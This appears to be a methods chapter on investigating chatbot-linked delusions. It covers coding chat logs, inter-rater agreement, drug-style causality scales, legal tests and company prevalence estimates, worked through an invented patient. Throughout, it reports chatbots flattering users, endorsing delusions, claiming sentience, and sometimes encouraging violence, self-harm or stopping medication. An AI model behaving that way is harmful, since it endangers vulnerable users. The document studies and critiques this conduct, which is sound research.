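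**Sending the analysis to the data** means that researchers never see the transcripts. They write a program, and the hospital, company or user who holds the data runs it and returns only the results. The researchers can test the program on synthetic transcripts first, but they won't notice if it mistakes a user's joke for a delusion in the real ones. They also have to trust the data holder to use all of the data, which is a problem if a company is analysing evidence against itself.

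### Choosing protections for M.'s transcript

| Purpose | What has to remain visible | What the public gets | Who sees the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalism | What the chatbot wrote, and in what context | Short exact quotations from the chatbot, a paraphrase of M.'s side, and a rough age and region | The reporter, an editor and an independent clinician, with M.'s consent |
| Research | How the researchers reached their results | Counts, paraphrased examples and labelled synthetic samples | The research team, and other approved researchers in a secure room |
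| Regulator | Exact times, model versions and settings, so that officials can investigate the product | A summary without M.'s personal details | Named officials, who keep M.'s identity in a separate file |
| Court | The full wording and provenance, so that each side can challenge them | Filings with redactions that the court allows | The judge, both sides' lawyers and their experts |

Before publication, M.'s researchers should ask someone outside the team to try to identify M. from whichever version they choose. That person should know about the sister's post, search the web for every exact quotation, and try using a language model that runs on the university's own computers. M. should also read the final version, because M. may notice a detail that a colleague would recognise but a stranger would miss.

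## Coding what happened in the transcripts

M.'s researchers have permission to read all 4,000 messages, but quoting a few of them can't show what the chatbot usually did. They need counts, such as how many replies endorsed a delusion and in which weeks. They can get these by coding the messages, which means labelling each one according to written rules. People code a sample, a language model codes the rest, and people check the model's labels.

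The fullest example so far is a Stanford-led study in which Moore and colleagues coded 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations in 19 users' chat logs.

### Writing a codebook

Five members of the Stanford team wrote a codebook, which defines each code and gives examples. They first read in full the first three logs they received, along with samples of others, and noted what recurred. With help from a psychiatrist on the team and questionnaires that clinicians use to rate psychosis, they drew up 53 codes and cut them to 28. Then, in each of three rounds, they coded some messages by hand, compared the results with a language model's, and rewrote the rules that had caused disagreement.

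A chatbot's message counts as endorsing a delusion if it explicitly treats something impossible or extremely implausible as true. Fiction, jokes and metaphors don't count, and neither do widely held beliefs such as astrology or the common religions. Each code comes with up to 12 examples that fit and 12 that don't, with reasons.

Readers need these definitions to interpret the results. The code for a chatbot claiming to be sentient covers "I love you" as well as explicit claims of consciousness. The codes for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, include things a good teacher might write, such as "You're on the right track" or a summary of what the user has just written.

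### Measuring agreement between coders

If two people apply the same rules to the same messages and often disagree, the counts depend on who did the coding. The share of messages on which they agree is a poor measure of this, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each coder used each label as often as they actually did, but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

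Suppose two researchers read 100 of the chatbot's replies to M. and decide whether each endorses a delusion.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 20 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 60 |

- Observed agreement: (20 + 60) ÷ 100 = 0.80
- Expected agreement, since each coder answers yes 30 times: (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.58
- Kappa: (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

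Researchers usually call a value between 0.41 and 0.60 moderate and one between 0.61 and 0.80 substantial, though these labels are only a convention.

The correction matters most for rare behaviour. If two coders each flagged two of 100 replies as encouraging self-harm, with no overlap, they would agree on 96 replies. Kappa would still be slightly below zero, because they never agreed that a particular reply encouraged self-harm.

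### Recruiting 19 users and coding their logs

Moore and colleagues ran an online survey from September 2025 to January 2026 that asked volunteers to describe their experience and upload their chat logs. They advertised the survey on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. The Human Line Project supplied more logs with the users' consent, after removing identifiers. Relatives shared some of the logs. One of the users had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

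The team left out eight logs in other languages, logs without apparent evidence of delusions, and files that were hard to process, such as images. The finding that all 19 users showed delusional thinking therefore results from how the researchers chose the logs.

Reading everything would have taken too long, so the team used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to code the messages. For each code, the model read one message and the three before it, copied out any words that fitted the definition, and gave a score from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more usually counted as a match, but the threshold was 9 for codes about self-harm and violence. Asking for the exact words makes the model's decisions quicker to check. But three earlier messages often give too little context. If M. had asked for a science-fiction story 50 messages earlier, neither the model nor a person with the same extract could tell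 that a reply was part of the story.

To test the model, the researchers took 20 messages for each of the 28 codes, half chosen at random and half from the model's matches. Three people coded each of the 560 messages without seeing the model's answers. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.613 among the three people. Kappa between the model's answers and the majority answer of the three people was 0.566.

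The preprint's table of results shows where the second figure comes from. The model coded 299 messages yes, and people coded 191 yes. Their codes matched on 436 of the 560 messages (77.9%), compared with the 48.9% expected by chance. The model's mistakes were mostly overcounts, since it coded yes for 116 messages that people coded no and missed only 8 that people coded yes.

On the 280 random messages, which are more like the logs as a whole, kappa was 0.448. The model flagged 49 of them and people flagged 25, including 19 that the model also flagged. The coders were all co-authors who knew the codebook well, so outsiders might agree with one another less often.

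### What the chatbots wrote

The table sets the study's rates for six chatbot behaviours beside the results of the human check.

| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Flagged messages that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Summarised what the user had written | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
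| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The sentience finding seems reliable. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. The figure for grand significance is much less reliable. If people confirmed only 4 in 13 of all flagged messages, the true rate would be about 12%, not 37.5%. People also agreed poorly with one another on this code (kappa = 0.167), so its definition may be too vague.

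These percentages are averages across users, so a few people with very long logs don't dominate them. One user supplied 121,415 messages and another supplied 125, and the three largest logs contain 57% of the total. The model flagged 45,086 chatbot messages as romantic. If chatbots wrote about half of all messages, that is 23% of their output, but the average per user is only 9.1% because the romantic messages were concentrated in some of the longest logs.

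The March 2026 preprint gives conflicting figures for three findings. It reports sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 70% in another. It gives the number of users who expressed romantic interest first as 19 and later as 15, and the share of cases in which chatbots encouraged violence as both 17% and a third. The figures to use are more than 70%, 15 users and 33.3%, which Moore and colleagues give in their summary of the version published at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

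The preprint's tables suggest how two of the errors arose. Fifteen users had at least five messages flagged as romantic, so the count of 19 may include people with only one or two. The 17% is probably the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence (16.7%), copied into the wrong sentence.

News coverage can add its own errors. The material consisted of 4,761 conversations from 19 people, but Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’*, an article for the general public, describes it as 19 conversations.

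### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Because the stakes were high, two researchers read every user message that the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages (85%), but only 82 of the 133 violent ones (62%). Without this check, the study would have reported 51 more violent messages than the researchers confirmed.

The researchers then looked at what the chatbot wrote in the next few messages. The counts below are approximate because they were calculated from the published percentages.

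| Chatbot's response | After 69 suicidal messages | After 82 violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% (47) | 59.6% (50) |
| Discouraged the harm or, for suicide, suggested outside help | 56.4% (40) | 16.7% (14) |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 9.9% (7) | 33.3% (28) |

The last row, which has had the most attention, needs the most caution. People checked all the flagged user messages but only a sample of the chatbot's replies. In that sample, they confirmed only 3 of 10 replies flagged as encouraging violence and 3 of 10 flagged as encouraging self-harm. At that rate, the 28 cases of encouraged violence would shrink to about 8. However, the rate could well be higher straight after a violent message than elsewhere in the logs, and a sample of 10 is compatible with anything from about 7% to 65%. The figure for discouraging violence is equally uncertain, since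 people confirmed only 3 of those 10 flags too.

The 82 messages came from at most 19 users. Only 2 of the 19 had five or more confirmed violent messages, and only 3 had five or more suicidal ones. A single reply can also count more than once when someone sends several such messages in a row.

The study establishes that chatbots sometimes encouraged violence. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company, believing that they had killed the user's AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested trying to resurrect her first and treated revenge as acceptable afterwards. To find out how often this happened, someone would have to read all the flagged replies, 179 for violence and 106 for self-harm. Two people could probably do that in a couple of days.

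Reading the flagged messages can't reveal the ones the model missed, which would probably include some euphemisms for suicide. If the model missed one in every 10,000 of the roughly 200,000 user messages, there would be another 20 to add to the 69. The 10 random messages checked for each code are far too few to detect such a rate.

### Checking a model's work on M.'s transcript

M.'s researchers can avoid some of these problems by checking unflagged replies as well as flagged ones. Suppose their model flags 600 of the chatbot's 2,000 replies as endorsing a delusion. They read a random 100 of the flagged replies and confirm 75. They also read a random 100 of the unflagged replies and find 4 that the model missed. The corrected estimate is 600 × 0.75 + 1,400 × 0.04 = 506, or about 25% of the replies instead of the 30% the model flagged. For the most serious codes, such as encouraging self-harm,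 they should read every flagged reply.

They can't reuse the Stanford kappa. M.'s consent form allows only a language model run on the university's own computers, and a different model will make different mistakes even with the same codebook. *DelusionEval*, which replayed parts of these logs, shows how easily a kappa measured for one model can be cited for another. Moore and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to score the replies, but the kappa of 0.566 they cite was measured on Gemini's coding in the first study.

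Other teams can now test the codebook on real text. Under Stanford University's *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026), researchers can apply for 725 short excerpts of anonymised conversation if they promise not to identify anyone or pass the data on. Independent coders could check whether they agree with the original team's coding, but not how common each behaviour was, because the team selected the excerpts to illustrate particular codes.

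### What the design cannot show

The 19 users chose to take part, which introduces selection bias. Some of their logs are also selective, since five users supplied only one conversation each, perhaps the one that seemed worst.

Because the study had no comparison group, it also can't show which behaviours were unusual. Chatbots may praise nearly everyone in most of their messages, in which case the 65% figure doesn't distinguish these users from the many who came to no harm.

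The study found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This does not show that romantic messages keep people talking, because the analysis adjusted only for how far through the conversation each message came, not for differences between users. If one user has romantic conversations of 1,000 messages and another asks practical questions in conversations of 20, romantic messages will predict long conversations even if they never kept either user talking. The preprint calls the result a correlation, but its conclusion states that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

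Another correlation arises partly because the codes' definitions overlap. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience in the next three messages. "I love you" counts as both romantic interest and a claim to have feelings, so the two codes would often occur together regardless of the chatbot's effect on the user.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, models how the user and the chatbot influence each other's delusional content, and how that influence builds up and fades. This is a better way to study whether the user or the chatbot leads, but the logs again come only from people who showed delusional thinking.

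Codes also describe what people typed, which may differ from what they believed, and interviews can help reveal the difference. For *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from an online community for those who had been through such episodes, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees described dismissing their families' concerns, which a chat log may never mention. According to Moore and colleagues, many of the 19 users took part in these interviews, and their accounts matched their logs. This agreement supports the logs' accuracy, but the interviews don't add an independent group of cases.

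### What comparison transcripts would add

Suppose researchers coded the logs of similar users who reported no harm, and found that the chatbot praised them in 60% of its messages and claimed sentience in 2% (both figures are invented). Praise would then look like normal chatbot behaviour, but claims of sentience would deserve much more attention because their rate in the harmed group was 21.2%.

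| Comparison | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same users' earlier conversations | Whether the chatbot's behaviour changed as the delusions developed | Nobody may know when the delusions began |
| Heavy users who report no harm | Which behaviours are normal in long conversations | They may talk about different things |
| People with a history of psychosis who used a chatbot and stayed well | Which replies set the harmed cases apart among vulnerable people | They are hard to find and recruit |
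| The same user messages sent to other models | Whether another chatbot would have replied differently | The user's later messages still respond to the original chatbot |

The first comparison may not need new volunteers. Eleven of the 19 logs have dates, and each of these covers 346 to 1,006 days, so many probably include months of ordinary use. M. agreed to share only the six weeks before the hospital admission, so the researchers would have to ask M. again for anything earlier.

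Donated histories from paid panels are an obvious source for the second. The comparison users should have talked to the same model at about the same time, because Kirgis and colleagues saw one model's behaviour reverse within two months. They should also have sent a similar number of messages, since some of the behaviours become more common as a conversation goes on.

*DelusionEval* provides the fourth kind. In its tests, GPT-5.4 scored 15.6% for delusional behaviour and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the test replies meant to measure this, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots and 5.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The users' words alone therefore can't explain the replies. Newer and larger models were not consistently better, so a company can't assume its next release will fix the problem.

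Whichever comparison they choose, researchers should mix the transcripts and hide from coders which group each came from. A coder who knows that M. ended up in hospital may see a delusion in a reply that would seem harmless in someone else's log. Researchers should also check the language model's accuracy separately in each group. If the comparison users write more fiction, for instance, the model may wrongly flag more of their messages, which would hide a real difference.

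The chatbot's replies depend partly on what the user writes. Somebody who asks about consciousness every day will receive more replies about it than somebody who asks for recipes. A fairer test would compare replies to messages from both groups that raise the same subject, such as whether the chatbot has feelings.

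## Judging whether the chatbot contributed to the harm

Careful coding of the conversations could show that the chatbot endorsed M.'s delusions in a quarter of its replies, but not whether M. would have become ill without the chatbot. Researchers studying M.'s case can apply the scales that drug regulators use to assess causality to judge that.

### The two most common scales

In *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024) reviewed the available methods and found no universally accepted standard. The two most commonly used are the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, and the Naranjo scale.

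An assessor using the WHO-UMC system weighs the whole case and picks one of six categories.

| Category | Timing | Other causes | Stopping and restarting the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the event | Plausible response to stopping; the event returns on restarting, if that test is necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely to explain it | Reasonable response to stopping; no restart needed |
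| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain it | Information on stopping may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Provide plausible explanations | Not part of the criteria |
| Conditional | More data needed, or under examination | | |
| Unassessable | Information insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it | | |

For "certain", the event must also be a specific medical disorder or a recognised effect of the drug.

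*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) uses ten scored questions to judge whether a drug caused a reaction. A total of 9 or more means the drug is a definite cause, 5 to 8 a probable cause, 1 to 4 a possible cause, and 0 or less a doubtful cause. An answer of "do not know" scores 0.

To score M.'s case, suppose the transcript and hospital notes contain these invented facts. M. is a nurse who has had depression but no known psychosis. M. began using ChatGPT heavily in week one, slept badly from week three while working some night shifts, and first wrote about secret signals in the staff rota in week four. Staff took M.'s phone and started an antipsychotic on the day of admission. Nobody tested M. for drugs. M. improved over three weeks and has not gone back to the chatbot.

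| Question, adapted for a chatbot | Yes / no | M.'s answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | +1 / 0 | Published cases exist, but with other possible causes | 0 |
| Did the illness begin after the exposure? | +2 / −1 | Yes, as far as anyone knows | +2 |
| Did it improve after stopping? | +1 / 0 | It improved, but on an antipsychotic | 0 |
| Did it return on restarting? | +2 / −1 | M. has not restarted | 0 |
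| Could another cause alone explain it? | −1 / +2 | Severe sleep loss, perhaps from night shifts | −1 |
| Did it return on a placebo? | −1 / +1 | Not applicable | 0 |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | Not applicable | 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose? | +1 / 0 | Use and symptoms grew together, but either could have driven the other | 0 |
| Did a similar reaction happen before? | +1 / 0 | None known | 0 |
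| Does objective evidence confirm the illness? | +1 / 0 | Clinicians observed the delusions | +1 |

M.'s case scores 2 ("possible") and is also "possible" under the WHO-UMC criteria. But an assessor who gave M. the benefit of the doubt on earlier reports, improvement, other causes and dose would score it 8 ("probable").

### Applying the criteria to M. and to published cases

**Order in time** can rule out a cause more easily than it can confirm one. The relevant date is that of M.'s first symptom, which may be weeks before the admission. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with mania and psychosis whose chat log began three months before she reached hospital. The chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers, but she had also stopped sleeping, probably had a viral illness, and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Based on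 the order of events alone, any of these could have contributed.

A transcript helps most in judging **plausibility**, because an investigator can read exactly what the chatbot said. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin quote ChatGPT's replies to a man in his 30s who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. When he asked what mania was, it told him, "You're not broken. You're expanding". It also gave him branding advice for publicising his revelations. These replies could plausibly strengthen a grandiose belief. But ChatGPT also advised him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

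**Other causes** matter most in this man's case. He had slept about five hours in six nights, was worried about money and was still affected by a parent's death. The conversation he gave the doctors started after he had taken the drugs. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the likelier cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

The answer to the Naranjo scale's question about other possible causes can change the score by three points. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* reports a score of 4, "possible", for an antibiotic suspected of causing psychosis. The patient was also taking other drugs that act on the nervous system. The score would have been 7, "probable", if the doctors had been able to rule those drugs out as causes.

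M.'s past depression does not lower the score, because under the scoring rules in LiverTox, a US government reference on drugs and the liver, a susceptibility factor is not an alternative cause. Sleep loss is harder to classify. It is an alternative cause if night shifts kept M. awake, but part of how the chatbot did harm if M. stayed awake to chat. The 13-year-old girl later said she would stay up for five hours at night talking to her chatbot. Comparing the transcript's timestamps with M.'s rota could help show why M. lost sleep.

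**Improvement after stopping** chatbot use is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to the harm when treatment begins at the same time. *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State*, a review of drug-induced mania, makes this point about patients who stop a suspected drug and receive an antipsychotic. Manic episodes can also end on their own. In Shah and Morrin's case, hospital staff restricted the man's use of ChatGPT while he was receiving the antipsychotic olanzapine and help with sleep. He later stopped olanzapine and kept improving, but by then he was also avoiding psychedelics and attending group therapy.

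**Return of symptoms on resuming use** is the most informative criterion. According to the mania review, restarting the antibiotic clarithromycin consistently brought mania back in five patients. The nearest published equivalent for a chatbot is the case of the 26-year-old woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother, first reported in *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025). According to the summary in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, her symptoms returned while she was still using AI, but after she had stopped her medication. Stopping the medication could explain the relapse.

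Nobody should ask M. to resume chatting as a test. Investigators can instead look in the transcript for a natural experiment, such as a break in chatting caused by a holiday or a lost phone.

**Dose** is better measured by the daily number of replies coded as endorsing a delusion than by the number of messages. M. could have sent 200 messages in a day about recipes. The coded count is closer to the exposure that the harm claim is about, but it would still rise if M. became more delusional and raised the subject more often.

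### Which missing facts would change M.'s category

| New fact | WHO-UMC category | Naranjo score |
|---|---|---|
| M. told a colleague about the secret signals a month before the first chat | Unlikely | −1 |
| A stored blood sample from the admission contains a stimulant | Possible, with the drug now a likelier cause | 2 |
| A drug test is negative, M. was staying up to chat on nights off, and the beliefs faded during five days in week five without the chatbot or medication | Probable | 6 |
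| All the facts in the row above, and the beliefs returned when M. resumed chatting | Probable | 8 |

Even the last row doesn't reach the top category on either scale. Delusions have many causes, and no feature distinguishes those caused by a chatbot, so they don't meet the WHO-UMC requirement for a specific event. M. might also have resumed chatting because the beliefs were already coming back.

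The first row is about what started the illness. A chatbot could still have made an existing illness worse, so investigators should assess each kind of harm separately. In Shah and Morrin's case, for example, ChatGPT discouraged the man from taking olanzapine. He refused it in the emergency department and told staff that a chatbot's advice had influenced him. The evidence that ChatGPT contributed to this refusal is much stronger than the evidence that it contributed to his mania.

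A category can also change because of what happens to the patient later. Two months after her mania, the 13-year-old girl had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, which could explain the mania without a chatbot. M.'s assessment should therefore be dated and reviewed after about a year.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

M. decided when to chat, for how long and about what, whereas a doctor normally sets the dose of a medicine. M. also shaped the chatbot's replies by writing half of the transcript. No two users of a chatbot receive the same text, unlike people who take the same tablet and receive the same chemical. A published case involving GPT-4o is therefore only indirect evidence about a later model.

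Early illness can also cause heavy chatbot use (reverse causation). *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings talking to a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. Someone who saw only those conversations could easily conclude that they had caused his psychosis. The chatbot may still have harmed him, because it endorsed his fears about the medication and he no longer took it as prescribed.

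To check for reverse causation, researchers studying M.'s case can look for early signs of illness outside the chats, in texts to M.'s sister, work records or notes on M.'s phone. They can also check who first mentioned the secret signals. If M. mentioned them first, the idea probably didn't come from the chatbot, although the chatbot could have strengthened it. If the chatbot did, the researchers should look for earlier messages that led up to it.

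Stopping a chatbot gives less clear evidence than stopping most drugs. A doctor who suspects that a tablet has caused a rash can often withdraw it and wait, but a severely psychotic patient usually needs treatment at once, which makes it harder to tell whether stopping the chatbot helped. Restarting is also hard to interpret if effects of the earlier use remain. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient who became depressed again on restarting a diabetes drug, but treats the relapse only as supportive evidence because about a quarter of the earlier exposure was probably still in the body. M. would remember the earlier conversations, and the chatbot might have stored them, so it may be impossible to restart without the influence of earlier use.

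### How far trained assessors agree

Naranjo and colleagues had two doctors and four pharmacists judge 63 published cases. The assessors first used only definitions of the categories, then used the scale six weeks later. Agreement between pairs of assessors rose from 41–57% to 83–92%, and kappa from 0.21–0.37 to 0.69–0.86. Most of the remaining disagreement was about alternative causes, which is also the hardest question in M.'s case.

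Other teams have had less success with the scale. LiverTox cites a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries, in which two reviewers using the scale agreed on only 45% of cases (kappa = 0.17). Their kappa was 0.71 with a scale designed for the liver, so a scale designed for chatbots might also do better.

*Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of the WHO-UMC system on 48 hospital cases, each judged by two of four experienced assessors. The pairs agreed on 71% of cases (kappa = 0.61). When one assessor chose "definite", the other always did too, but they matched only 55% of the time for "probable" and 60% for "possible". Most chatbot cases will probably fall into these two middle categories.

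Practice helps assessors agree. In Ha, Kim and colleagues' *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality Assessment* (2026), three experts missed their own target for agreement in a first trial. After discussing how to interpret the criteria, they reached a kappa of 0.762 on 337 pairs of drugs and events. Two assessors agreed on every question in all 150 reports used in Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues' *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (2026), but that result is so far from the others that nobody should expect to match it.

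None of these studies included chatbots, and assessors who agree can all be wrong. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* warns that doctors tend to overestimate the likelihood that a drug was responsible. M.'s researchers should have at least two clinicians score the case separately, publish each clinician's answers, and say where the answers differ. A rating of "possible" alone would not show whether the doubt concerns M.'s sleep, the missing drug test or the timing.

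### Catalyst, amplifier, coauthor and object

The drug scales grade the strength of a causal link but don't describe what the chatbot did. Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous have proposed four roles for the chatbot, which Torous, a psychiatrist, explains in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026).

- A **catalyst** triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis.
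- An **amplifier** makes existing symptoms worse. Torous gives the example of a person managing a known illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake all night.
- A **coauthor** helps to develop a harmful story over many exchanges. Torous cites a teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot had reinforced his claim to be an assassin.
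- An **object** is what the delusion is about. Someone developing schizophrenia may believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers, and would probably still develop schizophrenia if the chatbot disappeared.

Torous thinks chatbots are very rarely catalysts for illness and wants clinicians to ask whether the chatbot was a catalyst in each case. That would distinguish new illness from existing illness, but a chatbot also does serious harm if it worsens a manageable illness so much that the person has to be hospitalized.

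The roles overlap because they describe different things. Whether a chatbot was a catalyst or an amplifier depends on the person's history, whether it was a coauthor depends on the conversation, and whether it was an object depends on the content of the belief. M.'s chatbot could have been both an amplifier and a coauthor. A chatbot can also be the object of a belief without having caused anything.

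In the Vanderbilt study, Bergson and colleagues assigned each patient a single role, and they never assigned the role of coauthor. This may be because they worked from clinical notes, which rarely record how a story developed from one message to the next. Their raters agreed on 83.3% of the classifications. If both raters assigned the roles in about the same proportions as in the final results, kappa would be roughly 0.68. The researchers note that nobody has clinically validated the system.

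### Clinical judgement and legal tests

When clinicians call a causal link "possible" or "probable", they aren't reporting a measured probability, and "possible" doesn't imply a probability below 50%. In US and English civil cases, however, the person suing normally has to show that the link is more likely than not. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. California courts often ask whether that conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if it wasn't the only cause.

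A clinician compares M.'s illness with what would have happened without a chatbot, but a court may need to compare it with what would have happened if the company had behaved properly. Suppose that even a carefully designed chatbot would have kept M. awake and led to the same illness. The company's fault would then not have contributed to the harm, even though the chatbot did. M. would have a stronger case if a safer version would have persuaded M. to see a doctor in week four.

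M.'s history of depression wouldn't necessarily defeat a claim, since defendants generally can't escape liability because the injured person was unusually vulnerable. In cases about drugs and chemicals, US courts commonly require evidence that the product can cause the kind of harm alleged, and case reports alone seldom provide it. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the present evidence suggests how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

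### Studies that could give stronger evidence

**Replaying a conversation** with another model, as in *DelusionEval*, tests the model's conduct but not the person's outcome. The man in Shah and Morrin's case did this on a small scale when he gave a different model the same prompt and got a reply suggesting that he speak to a doctor. That is evidence that the original reply was avoidable, but it does not show that he would have gone to a doctor, because by his own account he was ignoring advice from his family, friends and doctors at the time.

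**A case-crossover study** compares each patient with themselves at another time. Researchers might check whether 100 patients had chatted through the night in the week before their symptoms began, and in a week two months earlier. Suppose 40 had chatted through the night only in the later week and 10 only in the earlier one. The estimated odds ratio is 40 ÷ 10 = 4, which suggests that overnight chatting is associated with onset. Patients who did the same in both weeks don't affect the ratio.

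This design controls for differences between people that stay constant, such as genes and past illness. It can't rule out reverse causation, because unnoticed early symptoms could have kept people up chatting. If chatbot use is growing generally, the later week would also show more use even if the chatbot did no harm, so researchers should check the same two weeks in people who stayed well.

**A cohort study** follows people from before they fall ill. Participants would donate chat logs and answer regular questions about sleep and unusual beliefs, so researchers could see whether a rise in chatting usually came before or after a rise in symptoms. Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies with chat logs. The cohort would have to be very large because first episodes are rare. At the invented rate used earlier, 20 first psychotic episodes per 100,000 adults a year, and with a tenth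 of adults being heavy users, a cohort of 100,000 would include about two cases a year among heavy users, or about four if heavy use doubled the risk. Researchers would see far more episodes if they recruited people who had already had one, but the results might not apply to people who have never been ill. Heavy users may also differ from others in loneliness or stress, which the researchers would have to measure.

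**A randomised trial** deals with those differences by assigning people to different versions of a chatbot at random. It would be unethical to give anyone a version designed to endorse delusions, but researchers could compare the current product with one that challenges delusions or suggests a break late at night. If 30% of people with a previous episode normally relapsed within a year and the safer version cut this to 25%, a trial would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in first episodes from 20 to 15 per 100,000, it would need about 1.1 million in each group.

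A chatbot company has enough users for the larger trial and can assign them different versions, but it doesn't have their medical records. It would need users' consent, a link to health services, and an independent committee that could stop the trial if one version was doing harm. Smaller trials could measure sleep or the strength of unusual beliefs, which change more often than people are admitted to hospital. A successful trial would show that the safer behaviour prevents some harm on average. It would not show what happened to M., but it would give M.'s clinicians much better evidence on whether the chatbot's replies could have contributed.

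## Measuring harm in company-held logs

A company that runs a chatbot can count how many users sent messages like M.'s last week, but outsiders have too few conversations to do this. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, Wang, Bilal and Zaman's study of donated histories from 2,626 US users would include about two such people, while OpenAI's logs for one week would include more than half a million.

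The company also knows how many accounts were active and which model wrote each reply. But it counts accounts, not people, and it sees only what people type. When M. went into hospital, M.'s account became inactive, as it would have if M. had gone on holiday.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October 2025, gives three pairs of figures.

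| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

That month, TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT had reached 800 million weekly users. The estimates therefore imply that about 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people belong to more than one group.

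To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing such conversations, checked its definitions with outside clinicians, and used a detection system to flag real conversations that matched. The announcement gives no sample size, dates or measured error rate. OpenAI calls the analysis initial and warns that the numbers may change materially as its methods improve.

Converting a weekly rate into a yearly one requires knowing how many of the same users appear from week to week. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in any given week, the yearly share could range from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to about 3.6%, if they are different people each week.

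The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and mentions hearing voices while asking for a recipe could count towards the 0.07%. Similarly, the 0.15% figure for suicide is not in itself evidence that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. An estimated 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. If each of them had such thoughts in only one week of the year, about 0.24% would have them in an average week, which is more than OpenAI's figure. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different ages and OpenAI's definition is narrower.

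Researchers were still relying on these estimates a year later, when Bergson and colleagues published their hospital study. The estimates describe ChatGPT in late 2025, when GPT-5 was its default model. Anyone applying them to the 1.2 billion weekly users of November 2026 would have to assume that neither the model nor its users had changed. OpenAI also cautions that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

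### How a small error rate can produce most of the flags

OpenAI explains in a footnote that its system has to allow some false positives (conversations flagged by mistake) to catch a useful share of the real cases. The company compares this with testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

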